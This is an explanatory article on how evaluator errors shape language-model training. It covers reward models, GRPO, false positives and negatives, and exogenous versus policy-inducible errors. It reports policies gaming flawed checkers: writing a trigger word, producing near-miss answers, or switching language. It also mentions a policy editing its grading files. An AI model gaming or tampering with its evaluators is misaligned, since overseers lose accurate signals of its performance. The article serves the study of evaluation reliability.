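# Evaluator errors fixed in advance and evaluator errors a trained policy can cause

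## What does it mean for an evaluator to be wrong while an AI model is being trained?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get much of their behaviour from a stage of training in which their answers are graded. The graders may be paid workers, members of the public, other AI models or short computer programs. All of them make mistakes, and the model learns from the mistaken grades as well as the correct ones. Some mistakes have nothing to do with how the model wrote its answer, as when a rater clicks the wrong button. Others happen because of how the model wrote it, for example in a confident tone or with an awkward fact left out.

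### The training loop

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. It can then continue documents fluently, but it makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large Meta model at this stage. Prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model gave the right name and then continued with scraps of unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further, answered the same prompt in two tidy sentences. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries responses, receives scores for them and is adjusted accordingly.

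In reinforcement learning, the model is called the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. In each training step, the policy receives a prompt and produces several responses, drawn at random according to these probabilities. An *evaluator* scores each response, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The process then repeats with another prompt, many thousands of times.

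Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, compares a group of responses to the same prompt using only their scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic evaluators, explains that GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that response. Suppose an evaluator approves six of ten responses (score 1) and rejects four (score 0). The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each approved response gets a push of about +0.82 and each rejected one a push of about −1.22. If the evaluator had approved all ten, every push would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

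People are too slow and expensive to score every response in such a loop. Developers therefore often put a *reward model* in their place, usually a second language model that they fit to a stock of human verdicts. The verdicts are mostly comparisons, because, as Lambert notes, telling the better of two answers from the worse is much easier than writing a good one. The reward model gives each answer a number, and the standard formula turns the gap between two numbers into a predicted chance that a person would prefer the first answer:

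chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. A gap of one point means a 73% chance that the person will prefer the higher-scored response, and a gap of two points means 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores until these predictions match the choices that people made. The reward model can then score as many responses as the training loop needs. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), developers can also refine the reward model partway through with new human judgments of the updated model's answers. Lambert reports that Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of such data collection.

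### Who or what does the evaluating

Paid raters are the traditional evaluators. They typically see two answers side by side and mark which is better, sometimes on an eight-step scale that doesn't allow ties, though developers then usually keep only which answer won. Raters work under contracts, and Lambert describes a small contract as lasting about six weeks and costing around $500,000, with many of the early batches discarded for poor quality.

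Unpaid users also judge a chatbot's answers, by clicking thumbs up or down or by choosing between two of them. On the public site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), users pick the better of two anonymous models. These users have no training as raters and may spend only a minute on a judgment.

Since about the time of GPT-4, language models have been good enough to judge other models' answers, and they are far cheaper than people, but their mistakes can be strange. Gupta and Joshi cite cases where researchers got these judges to approve a response that was only a single colon.

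The last kind of evaluator is a program that checks the answer. In mathematics it compares the final answer with an answer key, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests. These programs can be wrong, though developers have often treated them as close to infallible. For example, a checker that matches text may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". One audit in the survey ran mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer through four configurations of common checkers. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient accepted 95.2%.

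### Three rewards

These verdicts can be wrong only relative to some standard. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse, and its notation is useful throughout.

The *true reward*, R*, is the score an answer deserves by the standard the designers intend. The *evaluator reward*, R-human, is the score the evaluator actually gives. Despite the name, the evaluator can be a judge model or a test program as well as a person. R-train is the number used by the training algorithm. When training uses a reward model, R-train is that model's estimate of R-human. When a program scores every response directly, R-train equals R-human.

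R*, R-train and R-human differed in Wen and colleagues' experiments. One of their tasks was writing programs for hard algorithmic problems. R* was 1 if a program passed the complete set of tests for its problem, 34 on average, which people had written without time pressure. R-human came from computer science and engineering students who had ten minutes per program. In a pilot, the students relied on their own simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. To imitate them, the researchers set R-train to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the complete set. R-train correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement, which was nearly as high as the students' correlation with one another, 0.63. R* correlated with their verdicts at 0.49, so the students' judgments were closer to a crude two-test check than to whether the programs were correct.

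An evaluator makes an error when R-human differs from R* for the same answer. A reward model can add its own errors, where R-train differs from what a person would have said. It also inherits the habits of the people whose verdicts it imitates, so if hurried raters tend to like long answers, its scores will favour long answers too.

Whether a verdict is an error depends on what the designers wanted. Gupta and Joshi point out that choosing R* is already a decision. If a policy reaches the right number by faulty reasoning, approving it is correct if the standard is right answers and mistaken if the standard is sound reasoning. Some tasks have hardly any standard. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and no fact settles which poem is better. A rater's choice between them can be unrepresentative or careless, but it is hard to say how it could be false. For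 this reason, the clearest evidence about evaluator error comes from tasks with checkable answers, and it is less certain to apply to other tasks.

### False positives and false negatives

An evaluator with two possible verdicts can err in two ways. It can approve an incorrect answer, which is a *false positive*, or reject a correct one, which is a *false negative*. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use these standard terms in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Here are ten answers from one policy, with 1 for correct or approved and 0 for incorrect or rejected.

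| Answer | True reward R* | Evaluator reward R-human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | right |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | right |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | right |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | false negative |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | false positive |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | false positive |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | right |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | right |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | right |

The false positive rate is the share of *incorrect* answers that the evaluator approves, here two of five, or 40%. The false negative rate is the share of *correct* answers that it rejects, here one of five, or 20%. The overall error rate is three in ten. The evaluator approved six answers when only five were correct, so a developer who looked at approvals alone would think the policy slightly better than it is. With GRPO, answers 6 and 7, the two incorrect answers it approved, would get the same push of +0.82 as the four correct answers it approved.

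The overall error rate during training depends on the policy as well as the evaluator. For example, an evaluator might accept 40% of incorrect answers (its false positive rate) and reject 20% of correct ones (its false negative rate). If the policy improves from five correct answers in ten to nine, the expected number of errors per ten answers falls from 3 to 2.2, although the evaluator has not changed. The two separate rates don't change just because the share of correct answers does, but they can change when the policy starts producing different kinds of answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an evaluator, working without an answer key, whose false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model producing the answers got stronger.

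Real evaluators differ in which kind of error they make more often. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues tested two evaluators on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. By contrast, one reward model for mathematics in the survey accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

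### Optimization pressure

How much damage an error can do depends partly on the *optimization pressure*, or how hard the process pushes towards high scores. The simplest way to apply pressure is best-of-N selection, which leaves the model unchanged. A developer draws N answers to a prompt from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. In Lambert's example, which has five prompts and four answers to each, all twenty scores average 0.51, while the highest scores for each prompt average 0.76.

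Best-of-N applies more pressure as N grows. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact formula for the effect. For each answer, let U be the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than it does. If there are no ties, best-of-N multiplies the answer's probability by N × U^(N−1). With N = 4, a middle-scoring answer (U = 0.5) becomes half as likely and a top-scoring one becomes four times as likely. With N = 16, the middle-scoring answer falls to about 1/2,000 of its original probability and the top-scoring one becomes sixteen times as likely.

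Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and it has no natural stopping point like N. The usual restraint is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason: a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, then average over the answers that the new policy gives. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. Training then aims at the highest possible value of

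average R-train − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the optimization pressure. (Textbooks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* among them, often put β in front of the penalty instead, and then a large β means *less* pressure.) In the ideal case the problem has a neat solution, which Shapira and colleagues use as the basis of their analysis: the new probability of an answer is its old probability times e^(β × R-train), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Take two answers that start out equally likely, with scores of 1 and 0. At β = 1 the policy gives the first answer 73% of the time, and at β = 3 about 95%. R* appears nowhere in the formula.

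Best-of-N also causes drift, and the amount can be calculated from N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives it as log N − (N−1)/N, using the natural logarithm. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats this expression as an upper bound, which is safer when scores can tie. The expression equals about 0.64 for N = 4 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, so even a very wide search stays fairly close to the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning drifted much further than best-of-N to reach comparable results, and they conclude that drift is a poor measure for comparing pressure between the two methods.

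They also tested the penalty, with a large reward model standing in for the true reward, R*, so that they could measure it at every point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner. But at any amount of drift, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a drift penalty limits how far a policy moves towards whatever the evaluator approves, but doesn't change the mix of deserved and undeserved approvals.

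### Two raters with the same error rate

Suppose two raters grade the same starting model, which answers correctly half the time. The first judges every answer soundly but accidentally records the wrong verdict on a random 20% of them. The second approves answers that sound confident and rejects those that hedge, without checking whether they are correct. The starting model happens to sound confident in 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its incorrect ones, so both raters have a false positive rate, a false negative rate and an overall error rate of 20%. A developer who looked only at those rates could not tell the raters apart.

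A copy of the model trained on one evaluator's verdicts will behave very differently from a copy trained on the other's, for reasons the following sections explain.

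## Where is the line between an error fixed in advance and an error the policy causes?

The two raters with a 20% error rate respond differently when the model changes its wording. If the model can either state a correct answer confidently or hedge it, the rater who misclicks rejects each version 20% of the time, while the rater who goes by confidence always approves the confident version and always rejects the hedged one. The model can therefore move the second rater's error rate anywhere between 0% and 100% without its answers becoming more or less correct, but it can't change how often the first rater misclicks.

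### A causal definition

An evaluator's verdict depends on the response, on the evaluator's state at the time and on chance. For a person, the state includes mood, tiredness and strictness, and for a program it includes the version and settings. The response is either correct or incorrect, but it also has many other features: its tone, length and format, the reasoning it shows and, if it is incorrect, which wrong answer it gives. The definition concerns one probability:

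P(wrong verdict | prompt, correctness, other features of the response)

The test is to change features of the answer other than its correctness, such as its tone, while keeping the prompt the same. If the probability of a wrong verdict stays the same, the error is *exogenous*, meaning it comes from outside the policy. If the probability changes, the error is *inducible*. An *induced* error is an inducible error that the policy's own response actually caused.

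The test has to hold correctness fixed because an improvement in the policy can by itself reduce the total number of evaluator errors, even if every error is a misclick. This also makes the test easier to run, because the tester only needs to know that two answers are equally correct, not whether they are right or wrong. Equally correct answers deserve the same verdict, so if an evaluator approves one more often, its error rate must differ between them.

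Most evaluators probably make both kinds of error. Suppose a rater approves 10% of incorrect answers when they are plainly written and 40% when they sound confident. Out of 100 incorrect, confident answers, she approves 40, and she would have approved about 10 of those if they had been plainly written. The policy's confident tone accounts for the other 30, though nobody can be certain that it caused any particular approval.

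The test requires changing the response itself, because comparing existing confident and hedged answers can mislead. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) describe this problem for reward models in *RATE*. If the negative responses in a dataset also have more typos, comparing positive with negative responses will pick up the effect of the typos, even if the reward model ignores sentiment. They instead estimate how much the reward would change, on average, if one attribute changed and everything else stayed the same.

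To estimate this, they have a language model rewrite each response with the attribute reversed. The rewriting has side effects, such as GPT-4o nearly always fixing typos. So they have the model rewrite the result again to restore the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites, both of which lack typos. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the reward independently of the attribute. Confidence might well break that condition, since a model trying to sound surer may delete caveats that it won't restore when it hedges. The difficulty is general. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) shows that a poor approximation of the language outside the attribute being studied biases the estimate.

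A policy may also be able to exploit an evaluator's error even if the error's average effect is zero. For example, a rater might reward confidence on medical questions and punish it on legal ones, so that confidence has no effect on the average score. A policy that can tell the two kinds of question apart could still raise its score on both by sounding confident only on the medical ones.

Epidemiologists and psychologists face a similar problem when the thing they are studying affects how they measure it. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* calls such measurement errors directed, and treats this as a separate question from whether errors are correlated through a shared cause. Inducible errors are directed because the response affects its recorded score by a route other than its correctness. Raters who had the same bad training can also make the same mistakes, so their errors are correlated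 whether or not any response can influence them.

### Four sources of wrong verdicts

The simplest source of evaluator error is chance, such as a slip of the mouse or a randomly flipped label. The policy cannot affect these errors, and they have no pattern for it to learn.

Other errors come from the prompt or the working conditions. A checker might be broken for one subject and reject every answer in it, or night-shift raters might misclick more often than day-shift raters. These errors have a pattern, but if the extra mistakes are equally likely for all responses of the same correctness, the policy still can't do anything about them.

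A third source is a fixed rule that makes the evaluator misjudge certain responses. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add long decimal numbers, a task for which a perfect checker is easy to write, and deliberately built such rules into the checker. One flawed checker approved any response that contained a particular word, another approved wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, and a third rejected correct answers written in English.

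Finally, the policy can change the evaluator. A policy with access to the files used to grade it could edit them, and a rater who has read twenty good answers in a row might not check the next one. These changes can affect more than one verdict, and a later section covers them.

The line depends on whether the policy can influence the error, so "fixed in advance" is a poor description of the errors it cannot influence. Egashira and colleagues wrote their rules before training began and never changed them. Yet when the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about the fiftieth training step, because the policy had started producing more near misses. Conversely, a rater's tiredness on a particular day is not fixed before training, but it can still be entirely outside the policy's influence.

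Knowing where an error enters the training loop is not enough to tell whether it was fixed in advance or the policy causes it. Gupta and Joshi list four entry points: wrong answer keys, the settings that extract and compare answers, the checker or judge itself, and access that lets the policy tamper with any of these. Tampering always involves the policy, but the policy can also cause errors that come from the settings. For example, if the settings make the checker reject "0.5" and accept "1/2", the policy can cause an error by writing "0.5".

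### How published definitions compare

Researchers who train classifiers on mislabelled data drew a related line years ago. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls label noise instance-independent if, for a given true label, the chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on the item's features, and instance-dependent otherwise. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) describes a three-way split into noise that is completely at random, at random or not at random, modelled on how statisticians classify missing data, and warns that the split is not universally accepted. Inducible error looks a lot like instance-dependent noise. The important difference is that a policy writes the items the evaluator labels and keeps changing them in response to the labels, while a photograph in a training set stays the same.

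*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) draws a similar distinction in reinforcement learning, between uniform noise and noise correlated with features of the behaviour being compared. It finds that language models' mistakes resemble the second kind. Correlation is a weaker requirement than the causal test, for the reason Reber and colleagues give.

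Egashira and colleagues call an error random if, for a response of given correctness, it is independent of both the prompt and the response, and systematic if it is a function of the prompt and the response. Their distinction agrees with the causal definition on misclicks and trigger words, but not on errors that depend only on the prompt. For example, they classify the errors of a checker that rejects every answer in some subject as systematic, but these errors are exogenous because no change to the answer would prevent them.

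They also note that random noise has constant false positive and false negative rates throughout training, while the rates of systematic errors can change. But a rising false positive rate doesn't always mean that the policy is inducing errors, because the rate can also rise when errors depend on the prompt. Suppose half the prompts have a sound checker and the other half have a checker that approves 40% of wrong answers at random. If the policy gets half its answers wrong on both, the overall false positive rate is 20%. If it then improves to 10% wrong on the soundly checked prompts and stays at 50% on the others, the overall rate rises to 33% because most of its remaining mistakes are on the badly checked prompts, even though the policy has done nothing to trigger the checker's errors.

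Gupta and Joshi start from the same split and add a further distinction. A systematic false positive is *exploitable* if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. This depends on the policy as well as the evaluator. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the checker approved anything containing the word "python". Two models learned to write the word, but a third, which had already been through instruction training, never did, so the flaw never showed. Other flaws were harder to exploit. When the checker approved any response whose length fell within a certain range, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and a "python" rule that applied only half the time was hardly exploited. All of these errors are inducible, because a tester could change the verdict by rewriting the response.

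| Error | Causal definition | Egashira and colleagues | Gupta and Joshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclicks at a steady rate | exogenous | random | random |
| Checker rejects every answer in one subject | exogenous | systematic | systematic, not exploitable |
| Checker approves any answer with a word that the policy often writes | inducible | systematic | exploitable |
| The same checker, but the policy never writes the word | inducible | systematic | systematic, not exploitable |
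| Checker rejects correct answers in English | inducible | systematic | systematic, not exploitable |

The last row looks odd because a policy can get around this checker by answering in Chinese, and one of the models did. But Gupta and Joshi call only false positives "exploitable". This is reasonable because a policy gets undeserved approval by triggering a false positive but not by avoiding a false negative.

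Shapira and colleagues define a different quantity, the bias in raters' preferences. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and compare pairs of responses, one agreeing with the user and the other correcting the mistake. For each pair, they convert the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response into log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which is zero at 50%. The bias is the average of these log-odds over all pairs. If it is positive, a reward model that fits the raters' preferences exactly will, on average, score agreement above correction.

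This bias is an average of log-odds, so it can be negative even when raters choose the wrong response more often than not. Suppose the agreeing response is wrong in all ten pairs. Raters prefer it 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be absurd, so they choose the wrong response 54% of the time on average. But the log-odds are about +0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, and their average is slightly negative.

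Correctness also varies in their measure, because the agreeing response is wrong and the correcting one is right. A positive bias therefore shows that raters favour wrong answers of a kind the policy can produce, but not why. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like responses that feel supportive, or may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. The causal test would instead compare two equally wrong responses, one that repeats the user's mistake and one that makes a different mistake.

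### A wrong answer key

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 46 but the answer key lists 48. The key rejects 46 however the policy words it, which is an exogenous false negative. It also approves 48 but rejects 47, although both are wrong, so by the letter of the definition the false positive is inducible. Whether it occurs depends on which wrong answer the policy gives, not on tone or format.

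Whether the policy can use this depends on whether it can predict the entry. If 48 is a typing slip, the policy could only produce it by luck, or learn it if the same problem came up many times. But if whoever wrote the key made a natural mistake, the policy may be inclined to make the same one. Gupta and Joshi discuss a study that deliberately created this situation by using a model's own wrong answers as the key. (16.4% of the supposedly wrong entries turned out to be correct, because the original keys were incomplete or the comparison had failed.) They class these errors as ones the policy cannot exploit, and training on them erodes accuracy gradually instead of causing a collapse.

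One plausible reason is that each problem has its own trigger. No single habit wins approval across many problems, so the error is hard to learn as a strategy. By contrast, a checker in the same survey accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, so a policy could benefit from being slightly careless with large numbers in general. For programming tasks, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies the false positives of a test suite already in use, task by task, and whether the policy learns to seek them out. These flaws are specific to a task, but only certain wrong programs pass, so they are inducible in principle, and only training can show whether a policy finds them.

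### Tired raters

If a rater is tired at the end of a long shift and simply misclicks more often, her errors are exogenous. But if she stops reading carefully and approves whatever looks thorough, her errors are inducible because some responses trigger them, even though the policy did not cause her tiredness.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that something like this may happen on a large scale when raters are under sustained strain, for instance from disturbing material, heavy workloads and poor support. They define a *rater state shift* as a systematic, lasting change in a rater's condition during the work, and a *rater state confound* as a case where the recorded preference reflects that condition instead of a stable judgment of quality. If 20% of the labels come from raters in a shifted state, and that state makes them 15 percentage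 points more likely to prefer a certain kind of response, the overall preference for it rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits these labels exactly would then score that kind of response about 0.12 higher.

More labels would not remove this shift. State effects average out if they are independent and centred on the raters' normal judgment, but not if they mostly shift labels in the same direction. Correlation between raters is a separate problem, which makes the 3-point shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones.

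Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strained raters favour responses that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotion and put off giving advice. They make five predictions:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing content.
- Trained models show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
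- Models trained with different groups of raters differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models offer more validation relative to redirection, such as coping strategies or other help, when the user is in distress.
- On prompts that fall between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models tend to engage supportively and give fewer stock refusals.

The rival explanation is that developers simply trained their models to be warm, which should raise warmth about equally on all prompts. The proposed audit therefore uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and ambiguous safety cases. Auditors draw at least five responses per prompt from each model and measure, for example, how often validating phrases appear and how early the first one comes. They also compare the trauma and loneliness responses with human replies from peer support forums. The planned pilot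 would use three versions of one 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, from successive stages of its training.

The audit cannot establish that rater state is the cause, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. The pilot would only check whether the measurements are reliable and whether they detect the predicted pattern. Testing their first prediction requires records of individual raters that only the companies hold, and the published evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, not from people ranking chatbot answers. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. A controlled experiment in which raters judged the same pairs when rested and when strained would be more informative, but deliberately distressing people raises ethical problems.

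The policy's long answers can also tire raters. If a rater skims a long answer and misses a mistake in it, the answer's length caused the error, and testing a shorter version with the same mistake would show this. But reading long answers in the morning can also make her careless in the afternoon, when she may misjudge a short answer. Rewriting the short answer would make no difference, so a test on single responses would miss the policy's role. Detecting it would require comparing whole shifts, with some raters reading answers from a wordy policy and others from a terse one.

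### When presentation is part of the answer

The test assumes that someone can change how an answer is presented without changing its substance. This is easy with a sum, because the final number settles whether the answer is correct, but much harder with an essay. In *Content vs. Form*, Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026) tried to separate the two in persuasive essays by American school students. Students from richer backgrounds scored 0.67 points higher on a six-point scale. Kunievsky and Pertusi had a language model rewrite each essay in several styles with the arguments unchanged, and attributed 69% of the gap to content, 26% to style and 5% to differences in how graders scored the two groups.

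These figures rest on strong assumptions. A model fitted to the human grades predicted the scores of the rewritten essays, which no human graded. The calculation also assumes that content and style add separately to the score, although Kunievsky and Pertusi point out that raters may see a badly expressed idea as a weaker idea. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) reports a less successful attempt on 20,000 news headlines. The method was supposed to learn style separately from content, but it mostly learned the headlines' grammatical structure.

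Even if the separation worked perfectly, the 26% would not be an error rate, because writing tests are partly meant to measure style, and a grader who gives a better-written essay a higher score may be doing what the designers intended. Factual answers raise a smaller version of the same problem. "It is certainly 46" and "it is probably 46" give the same number but express different levels of certainty, and if the evidence is thin, the hedged version is more accurate. A tester who treats confidence as only a matter of presentation is assuming that the true reward ignores it.

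## What does training do with errors the policy cannot influence?

If a rater misclicks at a steady rate, their chance of approving an answer depends only on whether the answer is correct. The approval rates for correct and wrong answers are then enough to work out what training does on average. As long as the rater approves correct answers more often than wrong ones, training still pushes the policy in the right direction, but more weakly.

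### How errors weaken the signal

Write FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR and otherwise gets 0, so its expected reward is 1 − FNR. A wrong answer gets a reward of 1 with probability FPR, so its expected reward is FPR. Since R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, one line covers both cases:

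expected evaluator reward = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × R*

The term in brackets is *Youden's J*, the approval rate for correct answers minus the approval rate for wrong ones. Cai and colleagues prove this relation assuming that the two error rates are the same for every prompt and response, and that the errors are independent of how the policy draws its answers.

Suppose FPR is 0.1 and FNR is 0.2, so J is 0.7. A correct answer has an expected reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. If half the answers in a group are correct, the average is 0.45, so a correct answer is 0.35 above the average and a wrong one 0.35 below it. These distances are 70% of the 0.5 that a perfect evaluator would give. More generally, if a share c of the answers is correct, the group average is FPR + J × c. Subtracting this average cancels FPR and leaves J × (1 − c) for a correct answer and −J × c for a wrong one, which are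 J times the 1 − c and −c that a perfect evaluator would give.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, but this doesn't restore the lost strength, because random errors add to the spread of the scores. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a very large group, the average push on correct answers exceeds the average push on wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation. In the example above, this gap is 1.41, compared with 2 for a perfect evaluator. If the policy improves to nine correct answers in ten, the gap is 1.58, less than half of the 3.33 that a perfect evaluator would give. Random errors therefore slow the last stretch of learning more than the middle.

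If J is zero, the evaluator approves correct and wrong answers equally often, for example 70% of each. Training still makes individual answers more or less likely, but it doesn't favor correct answers on average, so the policy drifts. If J is negative, the evaluator approves wrong answers more often than correct ones, and training makes the policy worse.

In Rad and colleagues' equations, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero for any positive J and rises towards 100% for any negative J. The evaluator may approve a wrong answer by luck, and best-of-N selection favours lucky answers (a form of Goodhart's law), but the luck averages out over many training steps. The share does not fall on prompts that the policy never answers correctly, because training has no correct answer to reinforce.

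Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped unit-test verdicts at random, trained for 1,410 steps without a drift penalty, and averaged five runs per setting. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
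| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The order is as predicted, but J doesn't explain everything. The two settings with a J of 0.3 ended 1.4 points apart, with false positives doing more harm. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain this gap. When most answers are wrong, an evaluator that makes only false negatives approves very little, so its scores have a small spread and the few answers it approves are strongly reinforced. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, the opposite setting, with no false negatives, is better late in training, but a model that solves 16% of problems is far from that stage.

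The fall to 0.16% is also steeper than a J of −0.1 would suggest. Rad and colleagues note that their software gave a reward of zero to answers that ran past the length limit. If the model wrote longer answers as it got worse, these zero rewards would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

### Random flips in comparisons

The same arithmetic applies when raters compare two answers instead of approving or rejecting one. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a software fault reverses a random fraction f of their recorded choices. The recorded preference for A is then

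(1 − f) × p + f × (1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2f) × (p − ½)

The flips multiply the distance from an even split by 1 − 2f, which equals J when both error rates are f. If 80% of people prefer A and the fault reverses 20% of the choices, 68% of the recorded choices favour A. A reward model that fits the record exactly would put A 0.75 points ahead of B instead of 1.39. A stays ahead for any flip rate below 50%. At 50% the recorded choices are tied, and above 50% most of them favour B.

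This guarantee covers answers that raters compared directly. Reward models rank other answers by adding up gaps along a chain of comparisons, and flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. With 20% flips, a single five-point gap shrinks to about 1.4, while a chain of four one-point gaps shrinks to about 2.3 (0.57 each). If raters compared one answer with a reference directly and another only through such a chain, the reward model could rank the two in the wrong order. Comparing more pairs directly reduces this problem.

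### Deliberately flipping the rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of random errors in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, with four answers per problem, using PPO without a drift penalty. PPO is an older algorithm that subtracts a second model's prediction of the reward instead of the group average. For a randomly chosen share of the problems, they reversed every answer's reward, so that wrong answers scored 1 and correct answers scored 0.

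The model scored about 5% on MATH-500 before training. Its best score during training was 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of the problems, even though that much flipping reduced J to 0.2. With rewards flipped on 50% of the problems, J was zero and training collapsed.

Another experiment by Lv and colleagues casts doubt on whether the loss of under four points shows tolerance for errors. They rewarded the model for using stock phrases of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers. Its best score was 70.21%, though the score later declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. The reward with 40% flips therefore did less than two points better than a reward that ignored correctness. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly learned to solve these problems before reinforcement learning,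 and that training brought out ways of reasoning it already had. If so, the experiment with flipped rewards is a weak test of how well a model can learn something new from noisy rewards.

Other models did worse. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B, which Lv and colleagues also trained, collapsed with 30% of the problems flipped. J was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to weaker reasoning, since Llama did poorly even with clean rewards. Another possible reason is that J describes only the average update. Flips shrink the average but leave the random variation between updates about as large as before, and in a model that rarely answers correctly, that variation may do damage before the average update has had time to help. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that the gains from noisy and random rewards on Qwen2.5 models have failed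 to transfer to Llama or OLMo, another open family of models.

Lv and colleagues flipped whole problems because they expected flips of single answers to do little harm beyond slowing training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found the opposite. They trained two models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, where the reward was the share of tests passed. They compared four ways of applying the errors at a flip rate of 10%. The table shows the best score on 90 validation problems, where 1 means passing every test.

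| What the researchers flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a whole group of answers | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for a single answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

All four kinds of error have the same effect on an answer's expected reward, so the expected reward can't explain the difference. Plesner and colleagues show that flipping a whole group exactly reverses every push in it, so with a flip rate of p, the average push is 1 − 2p times what it would be without flips.

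Flipping single answers also changes the spread of scores within the group. If a policy answers a problem correctly all eight times and the whole group flips, every score changes from 1 to 0. The scores are still equal, so GRPO pushes none of the answers. If only one answer flips, GRPO pushes it by −2.65 although it is correct, and pushes the other seven by +0.38. With a 10% flip rate, 57% of such groups contain at least one flipped answer. Single flips could therefore keep disturbing problems that the policy has already mastered, although most of these comparisons rest on only one or two runs per setting.

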